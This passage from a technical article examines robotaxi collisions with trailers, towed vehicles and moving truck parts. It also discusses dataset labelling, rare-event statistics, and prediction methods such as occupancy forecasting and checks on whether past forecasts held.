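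An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, injuring no one, and Zoox then recalled 270 driving systems. Its software had mispredicted what another driver would choose to do, whereas the pickup in Phoenix was being towed and had no driver.

### Later collisions with trailers and projecting parts

Crash reports filed since January 2024 describe other robotaxi collisions with trailers and with parts that stick out from vehicles. The examples below can't be used to calculate a rate because, as NHTSA notes, companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive. The crash descriptions also leave out what the software had predicted.

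#### Robotaxis that drove into something

In February 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco was waiting behind a pickup with an enclosed car-carrier trailer, which had stopped in the lane with its lift gate down. The car moved right to pass at 4 mph, and its front left tyre hit a corner of the gate (Waymo, *Report 30270-10274*, 2025). In October, a Waymo car in Phoenix steered around a parked truck at 1 mph and hit the rear of the truck's flatbed (Waymo, *Report 30270-11836*, 2025). Neither obstacle was moving, so the errors were more likely about shape or clearance than motion.

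Two other collisions are more like the Phoenix problem because part of a parked truck was moving. In January 2025, also in San Francisco, a truck's operator was lowering a loading ramp as a Waymo car passed at 1 mph. The ramp touched the car's passenger side, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-9606* (2025).

Waymo's *Report 30270-14426* (2026) describes a similar collision in the city in March 2026. The car stopped when a truck's lift gate began to rise, then started a multi-point turn while the gate was still rising, and hit it at 1 mph. If software represents a parked truck as one box with a speed of zero, it cannot forecast that its ramp or gate will move. Waymo did not disclose whether its software represented the truck this way.

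Sometimes the moving part gives a car very little time to respond. In March 2026, someone swung open the rear door of a parked semi-trailer in Miami as a Zoox test vehicle approached at 17 mph in autonomous mode. According to Zoox's *Report 30610-14554* (2026), the door hit the vehicle's windshield and sensors, then rebounded and hit the person behind it.

#### Trailers that hit stationary robotaxis

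In many of the trailer collisions, the robotaxi had already stopped, but it could still have made a wrong forecast earlier, because a car can stop where a trailer is about to sweep across. The clearest example is a December 2025 collision in Brisbane, California. Waymo's *Report 30270-13507* (2026) describes a heavy truck that moved from the right lane to the left. The Waymo car drove up beside it in the right lane, and the truck then turned right across that lane into a parking lot. The car stopped, but the side of the trailer hit its front left.

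Drivers of long trucks often move left before a tight right turn, because a trailer cuts the corner. If the point where the trailer attaches follows a circle of radius R, and the trailer's wheels are a distance L behind that point, then in a long, steady turn the wheels settle on a smaller circle of radius

√(R² − L²)

With R = 15 m and L = 12 m, the smaller circle has a radius of 9 m, so the wheels run 6 m inside the path of the attachment point. A right-angle turn is too short for the trailer to settle fully into the smaller circle, so its wheels would cut in by less than 6 m.

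The truck in Brisbane may therefore have been starting its right turn when it moved left. If Waymo's software forecast an ordinary lane change, it mispredicted a joined vehicle. But Waymo did not describe the forecast or say whether the truck was signalling.

The tail of a trailer can also swing outward during a turn. In November 2024, a pickup in San Francisco was turning right with a shipping container on a gooseneck trailer, which attaches over the pickup's bed. The container's rear left corner hit a stationary Waymo car on the outside of the turn, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-9421* (2024). A test driver had taken over from the driving system before the impact.

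Other trailers hit Waymo cars while merging or reversing:

- In San Francisco in November 2024, a pickup merged while a Waymo car was beside its trailer. The car slowed, moved slightly right and stopped, but the trailer still hit it, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-9167* (2024).
- In Phoenix in February 2024, a Waymo car stopped for a truck that was about to back into a driveway, and the trailer hit the front of the car as the truck reversed (Waymo's *Report 30270-7313* (2024) gives the account).
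- In Los Angeles in May 2025, a Waymo car began to pass a box truck that had stopped partway through a multi-point turn. The truck reversed, the car stopped, and the trailer hit it, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-10673* (2025).

In the Los Angeles case, the software may have predicted that the truck would stay where it was. The other two cases look more like mistakes by the truck drivers, since the cars had slowed or stopped to give them room.

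The collision with the layout most like Phoenix happened in Austin in March 2025. An oncoming pickup was towing a dump trailer whose tailgate had swung open across the centre line, into the Waymo car's lane. Waymo's *Report 30270-10448* (2025) states that the car stopped as the pickup approached and the tailgate then hit it. So the car responded, unlike the southbound car in Phoenix, which by Waymo's account continued straight. This does not show that the recall update worked, because a tailgate coming toward a car is a different problem from a pickup moving ahead of it at an angle.

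A Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco encountered a similar obstacle two months later, when an oncoming van with a trailer took up part of both lanes. The test vehicle slowed, and its operator took over and stopped it, but the van scraped the test vehicle's side while passing, according to Zoox's *Report 30610-11099* (2025).

Joined vehicles can also separate. In May 2026, a camping trailer came off a pickup on a San Francisco hill and rolled back toward a Waymo car. The car stopped, and the trailer hit it, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-15194* (2026). Software that assumed the trailer would stay with the pickup would have been right only until the trailer came loose.

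### How datasets label joined vehicles

Prediction software learns from recorded traffic in which people or other software have marked the road users, usually with boxes. What it can learn about a tow truck and pickup depends partly on whether the dataset represents them as one box, two unrelated boxes, or two boxes with a label connecting them.

A single box would be crude, but it might have prevented both the Phoenix and San Francisco collisions. With the dimensions used earlier and a tow truck 2.4 m wide, a box around the tow truck and the pickup angled at 30 degrees would be about 4.4 m wide. The box would include some empty road, but forecasting that it would go straight would correctly place part of it in the Waymo car's lane. A single box for the bus would have had only one speed, which the Cruise car could have measured from the visible rear. But a single box cannot bend, so it would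 represent a truck and trailer badly in a turn like the one in Brisbane.

Two separate boxes can represent the bend between a vehicle and what it tows, but if no label connects them, a model has to infer from their movements that they belong together. It might do this for trucks and trailers, which are common, but a pickup towed backwards at an angle may hardly appear in the data.

A label for the connection between two vehicles would help only if it was specific enough. If "towed" covered both ordinary trailers and the Phoenix pickup, a model could learn that towed vehicles straighten after a bend, which the pickup did not do. To predict the pickup's path, the model would need the steer angle, or enough history to show that the angle between the pickup and the vehicle towing it was staying the same.

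However, motion prediction models learn from the paths that vehicles went on to take as well as from labels. A model could therefore learn to forecast a steady tow without any label for it, if the data contained enough examples with the heading measured correctly.

Public data on articulated trucks are scarce. *Mind the Hitch* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that few driving datasets focus on heavy trucks and that most truck datasets are proprietary, partly because it is hard to measure a long vehicle whose parts move separately. The paper also criticises MAN TruckScenes, which it calls the first public benchmark for trucks, for modelling a truck and its trailer as one rigid body. That criticism appears to concern the truck carrying the sensors, so it does not show how the dataset labels other trucks on the road.

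Zhu and colleagues built a simulated dataset in which the truck's own trailer can bend, and recorded the trailer's position ten times a second. They describe labeling every other road user with a position, size, orientation and an identity that stays the same over time, but they do not describe any label connecting one road user to another.

### Research on automated trucks

Much of the engineering work on articulation concerns an automated truck's own trailer. That problem is easier in one respect, because the trailer's presence, length and attachment point can be set in the truck's software in advance. A robotaxi has to determine these details about another vehicle's trailer from a distance.

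Years before the Phoenix collisions, Waymo had worked on the easier problem of tracking a truck's own trailer. *Lidar-based trailer tracking* (Chen, Lauterbach and colleagues, 2021), a Waymo patent filed in December 2018, describes using lidar on a truck to find the angle of its trailer. The software first determines whether the lidar is detecting the front or a side of the trailer. It then estimates the trailer's orientation, smooths the estimate over time, and combines it with known dimensions such as the trailer's length. One purpose is to keep the software from classifying the truck's own trailer as another object.

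The patent shows that Waymo's engineers had considered how joined vehicles bend, but not that the robotaxis in Phoenix used any of this to interpret other vehicles.

Zhu and colleagues measured what happens when a truck's software does not account for the bend between tractor and trailer. Their simulated truck had three cameras on the tractor and three on the trailer. To combine the images, the software needs the positions of the trailer's cameras, which move relative to the tractor whenever the trailer swings. The researchers tested several ways of estimating these positions in 87 simulated scenes with many turns.

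| Method | Error in trailer camera position | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the trailer never bends | 1.28 m | 0.058 |
| Estimate the bend from the camera images | 0.45 m | 0.103 |
| Use the true position | None | 0.129 |

The detection score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. With only the tractor's cameras, the score was 0.049. Adding three cameras with incorrect position data helped very little, while estimating their positions from the images roughly doubled the score. Even with the true positions, the score was low, which the researchers attribute to the detector being designed for rigid vehicles.

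Using earlier images reduced the method's position error by about 11% on straight roads and by about 37% in U-turns, where the trailer swings much further.

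## How rare are such objects, and how can software cope with them?

In the recall report, Waymo cited the "exceptionally low likelihood" of meeting a vehicle towed like the Phoenix pickup but gave no number. Public figures suggest a rate of roughly one in 10 million miles, since Waymo's cars had driven about that far without a human driver by February 2024 and had hit one such pickup. The two collisions count as one event because the same tow caused both.

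A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. If such tows turn up at random, the number that Waymo's cars hit over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly n is

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

The 95% range for λ leaves out values that would make the actual count of one surprising. At the lower end, there is only a 2.5% chance of one or more. At the upper end, there is only a 2.5% chance of one or fewer:

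1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 0.025

(1 + λ) e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 5.57

Dividing 10 million miles by these values gives a range from one in about 400 million miles to one in 1.8 million miles. Waymo uses the same method, the exact Poisson interval, for the crash rates on its safety page.

Waymo's description holds for an individual driver anywhere in that range. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), 220 million miles is more than 250 lifetimes of human driving, or roughly 880,000 miles each. Even at one such tow per 1.8 million miles, a driver would encounter one about once in two lifetimes.

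The estimate could be too low because it leaves out any such tow that a Waymo car passed safely, and encounters may be several times more common than collisions. It could also be too high, because this kind of tow was singled out only after it caused a recall. Many other things are equally rare, and one of them was likely to cause trouble first, so picking out that one afterwards makes it look more common than it is.

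The rate also depends on how narrowly one defines the object. A pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned is very rare, but a car sliding on ice or a truck with a misaligned axle also moves at an angle to its body. Software that predicts a vehicle's motion from its heading could mispredict the path of any of these.

### What a larger fleet does to a rare event

Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, according to the company's safety page. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the total had passed 300 million, according to the Chinese news report *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026).

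| By the end of | Driverless miles | Expected tows at one in 10 million | Expected tows across the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 10 million | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 22 | 0.6 to 123 |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 27 | 0.7 to 151 |
| October 2026 | 300 million | 30 | 0.8 to 167 |

Waymo has said its vehicles drive over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, an event that occurs once in 10 million miles would happen about every two and a half weeks.

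If the old software had stayed in the cars and the rate was one in 10 million, Waymo would have hit about 29 more such pickups by October 2026. That many collisions would almost certainly have led to another recall, but Waymo's later recalls have concerned hazards such as poles, school buses and flooded roads. Either the repair worked or these tows are rarer than the first estimate suggests, and the public record is not enough to tell which.

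### Why rare things are met often

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd scene, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. Together they occur once in 10,000 miles, so a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter 400 of them in that time. Engineers call this large set of individually rare situations the long tail. Fixing the software to handle one of the 1,000 kinds would take care of only 0.1% of the encounters.

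With more driving, a fleet encounters more kinds of rare objects, but never all of them. After 300 million miles, it has almost certainly encountered any kind that appears once in 10 million miles, but there is still a 74% chance (e^(−0.3)) that it has never encountered a particular kind that appears once in a billion miles.

Waymo has measured how much of its driving involves rare, difficult situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of such scenes, taken from Waymo's driving logs. In one test, automatic filters combining fixed rules with AI models that interpret images kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original distance, or one mile in 3,000.

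The researchers sorted the scenes into 11 groups. Seven cover construction zones, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, and manoeuvres on multi-lane roads. The other four are debris and animals, special vehicles, a hand-picked group, and a group for everything else. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest groups. The Phoenix pickup could have counted as a special vehicle because of the tow truck, or as a cut-in because it overlapped the next lane.

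The 0.03% is better read as a minimum, because reviewers saw only the scenes that the filters had kept. They could remove ordinary scenes but not add odd ones the filters had missed. The filters also relied on labels produced by Waymo's software, including its detections and predictions. If the software had labelled the pickup as an ordinary vehicle changing lanes, a filter might have missed it.

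Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) mentioned "one in a million events we navigate on a weekly basis". If the million refers to miles, the fleet would encounter each kind of event about four times a week at its current pace.

Unusual scenes still caused faults in 2026, even though Waymo's fleet had 30 times the experience it had in February 2024. Waymo filed the flooded-road recall in May. In June it recalled 3,871 systems because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, and it updated them all by the end of the month. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one of them because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and kept going. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers,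 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision or injury. That is roughly one incident for every 2 million miles the fleet drove, and the rate per freeway mile was higher. Waymo had no repair ready and took its cars off freeways, which California had already barred them from using. The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this fault on 6 November. Each November recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

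### Training and testing on known cases

Once a problem scene is known, the most direct remedy is to add it to the training data and the tests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a largely automated version of this process. A program called the Critic searches the fleet's logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better responses to the same scenes, trains the driving software on them, and tests the result in simulation before release.

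Waymo can also test scenes that its cars have never recorded. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial driving scenes. According to *Architecture Overview*, a summary on a personal website, the model is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and can produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, or describe a new scene in words.

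Engineers could use a tool like this to turn the Phoenix tow into thousands of variations. They could set the pickup at any angle from 5 to 45 degrees, face it forwards or backwards, and slow the tow truck to 10 mph, a speed at which the same error would cause a harder collision.

However, a generated scene can look realistic while the objects in it move incorrectly. A generator trained on ordinary traffic might make the pickup swing back into line behind the tow truck, and driving software trained on that scene would learn the mistake. Engineers could prevent this by specifying the pickup's path instead of letting the generator choose it, since the geometry of the tow is simple.

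Waymo adapts its driving software, simulator and Critic from one model, which it calls its Foundation Model, so all three could share an error, a form of common-cause failure. If that model wrongly predicts that angled vehicles will leave the lane, the simulator could show the pickup leaving, and the Critic could fail to flag the error. A real collision would still expose the problem, because the cars' sensors record what happened.

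Training on known cases would have prevented the Phoenix collisions only if someone had thought of this case beforehand. Someone could have, since towing manuals already warned about unsecured steering. But engineers have a long list of known cases to address, and this one would not have looked urgent before December 2023.

Knowing about a case does not guarantee that a software fix will work, either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's update for stopped school buses had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. School buses are far more common than pickups towed at an angle, so Waymo had many more examples to work with.

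### Models that reason about odd scenes

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so it can draw on general knowledge that is scarce in driving logs. In December 2025, Waymo described two components that work side by side. The faster one combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect objects. The slower one is a vision-language model that interprets rare or complicated scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. Both components feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

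Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so software that checks only for free space would drive past. The vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

In Phoenix, such a model might have recognised that the pickup was on a tow truck and had no driver, which would have ruled out the forecast of a driver turning left. It could still have made the other likely error of predicting that the pickup would straighten up like a trailer, because most towed vehicles do.

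Waymo says these models are "too slow for real-time control" and have too little spatial awareness on their own. The model would more likely have given a general warning to leave extra room. A car 10 m behind the pickup, closing at 2.6 m/s, had almost four seconds to act on such a warning, and longer if it recognised the tow from further away. Waymo has not published how long the slower component takes.

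The warning could also be wrong. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Such errors are more serious in a moving car than in a chatbot, where the user can ask again.

The public contest on WOD-E2E gives some evidence of how useful this kind of reasoning is. Entrants' software receives camera images, the car's recent movements and a simple direction such as "go left", then proposes a path for the next five seconds. Human experts have rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and the software scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. The usual alternative is to measure the distance from the path the car took, but this penalises other paths that would have been just as good.

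Xu and colleagues list systems using language models among the top entries, along with systems using diffusion models (which build up a path from random noise) and smaller conventional networks. Language models are therefore only one way to do well on rare scenes. The contest rates only the car's own path, so an entrant could do well on a scene like Phoenix by keeping its distance for some unrelated reason, while still forecasting that the pickup would leave.

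### Forecasting occupied space

Most prediction software forecasts one object at a time, after deciding what the object is and which way it faces. Another method divides the road into small cells and forecasts which cells will be occupied. Xu and colleagues mention UniAD, a research system that produces both kinds of forecast.

In the simplest version, the software measures how each occupied patch is moving and predicts that it will keep moving the same way. That would have worked in Phoenix because the whole pickup was moving straight ahead, so the forecast would have kept its front corner in the Waymo car's lane. The software would not have had to detect which end was the front, or that the pickup was being towed.

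The method also suits objects that change shape. When a parked truck's lift gate rises, the cells it occupies have their own speed. For the Cruise car behind the San Francisco bus, the cells of the visible rear section would have slowed with the bus, whatever the software assumed about the hidden front.

Assuming constant speed and direction is less accurate in ordinary traffic, where drivers turn and brake, as Uber's tests showed. Developers can instead train a neural network to forecast how the cells will change, but the network may learn from that traffic that an angled shape next to a turn lane usually moves out of the way. It could then make the Phoenix error without classifying the pickup.

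A car could use both methods and plan for the worse forecast. Such a car would have stayed behind the pickup, but it would also brake for many vehicles that really were leaving.

### Noticing that a forecast keeps failing

The Phoenix error should have been easy to detect, because the pickup stayed in the lane after every forecast. A car that compared its earlier forecasts with the pickup's actual movement could have stopped relying on them.

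Waymo's cars now have a separate validation layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risks a collision. Whether it would have helped in Phoenix depends on where it would have predicted the pickup to be a few seconds later. If it used the same forecast as the planner, it would also have treated the lane as clear. Waymo calls the layer independent, but wrote in December 2025 that the World Decoder, which predicts other road users' behaviour, also produces signals for validating paths. Neither that account nor the August 2026 post describes checking whether earlier forecasts about other vehicles were correct.

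Such a check could work as follows. The car keeps two forecasts for each vehicle, its usual one and a plain one in which the vehicle holds its present speed and direction. Once a second, it compares both with the vehicle's measured position. If E₁ is the error of the usual forecast, E₂ the error of the plain one, and σ the typical size of an error, Bayes' rule updates the odds in favour of the plain forecast:

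new odds = old odds × e^((E₁² − E₂²) / 2σ²)

Suppose σ is 0.5 m and the car starts by giving the plain forecast a probability of only 1%. If the usual forecast had the pickup moving along its own axis at 13 m/s, the predicted position would be 6.5 m too far left after one second. A single check would be enough to reject the usual forecast.

The trailer error is harder to catch because it is smaller. If the usual forecast was that the pickup would swing back into line, the middle of the pickup would be only about 0.9 m from its forecast position after one second. Each check would then multiply the odds of the plain forecast by about five, raising its probability from 1% to 5% after one second, 20% after two and 57% after three. Comparing headings as well would catch the error sooner, since the forecast would have the pickup almost straight while its body was still at 30 degrees.

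Three seconds would have been just enough, because a car that began 10 m behind the pickup would still have a gap of 2.2 m and would need 1.7 m to match the pickup's speed by braking gently at 2 m/s². If the planner began to slow at a 20% risk, the gap at that point would be 4.8 m.

Checking past forecasts suits the Phoenix problem well because nobody needs to have foreseen the tow. Forecasting occupied space from measured speeds could have been right from the start, but the check works with whatever prediction software the car already has.

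Such a check needs time, though, and some hazards leave very little. In the earlier example of the slowing bus, the forecast was wrong by only 1 m after the first second, and the car had to start braking within 2.5 seconds, so the check might not have raised the alarm in time.

### The cost of caution

Each of these methods can make a car slow down for no reason. Even a very reliable check will raise many false alarms because a fleet makes so many forecasts. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 20 mph spends 200,000 hours on the road. If each car checks ten nearby vehicles every second, the fleet makes about 7.2 billion checks a week. One false alarm per million checks would mean about 7,200 false alarms a week, or one every 550 miles.

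If a tow like the one in Phoenix appears every two and a half weeks, the check would raise about 18,000 false alarms for each one. That would be hard to justify for a minor collision. But the same check could also catch other mispredicted objects. If there were 400 of these a week, as in the example of 1,000 rare kinds, it would raise 18 false alarms for each mispredicted object.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. Braking gently for a little over a second slows it by about 6 mph, which passengers may hardly notice. Sudden hard braking could cause a rear-end collision.

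Waymo's safety data do not show how often that happens. Through June 2026, its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the 169 Waymo would expect of human drivers over the same distance. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96%. Other drivers following too closely, or robotaxis braking unexpectedly, could help explain the smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes. But the published totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

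Avoiding one hazard can also lead a car into another. In its construction-zone recall, Waymo wrote that its software had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". This contributed to the May incident in which seven cars entered closed lanes. As part of the repair, the cars now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.
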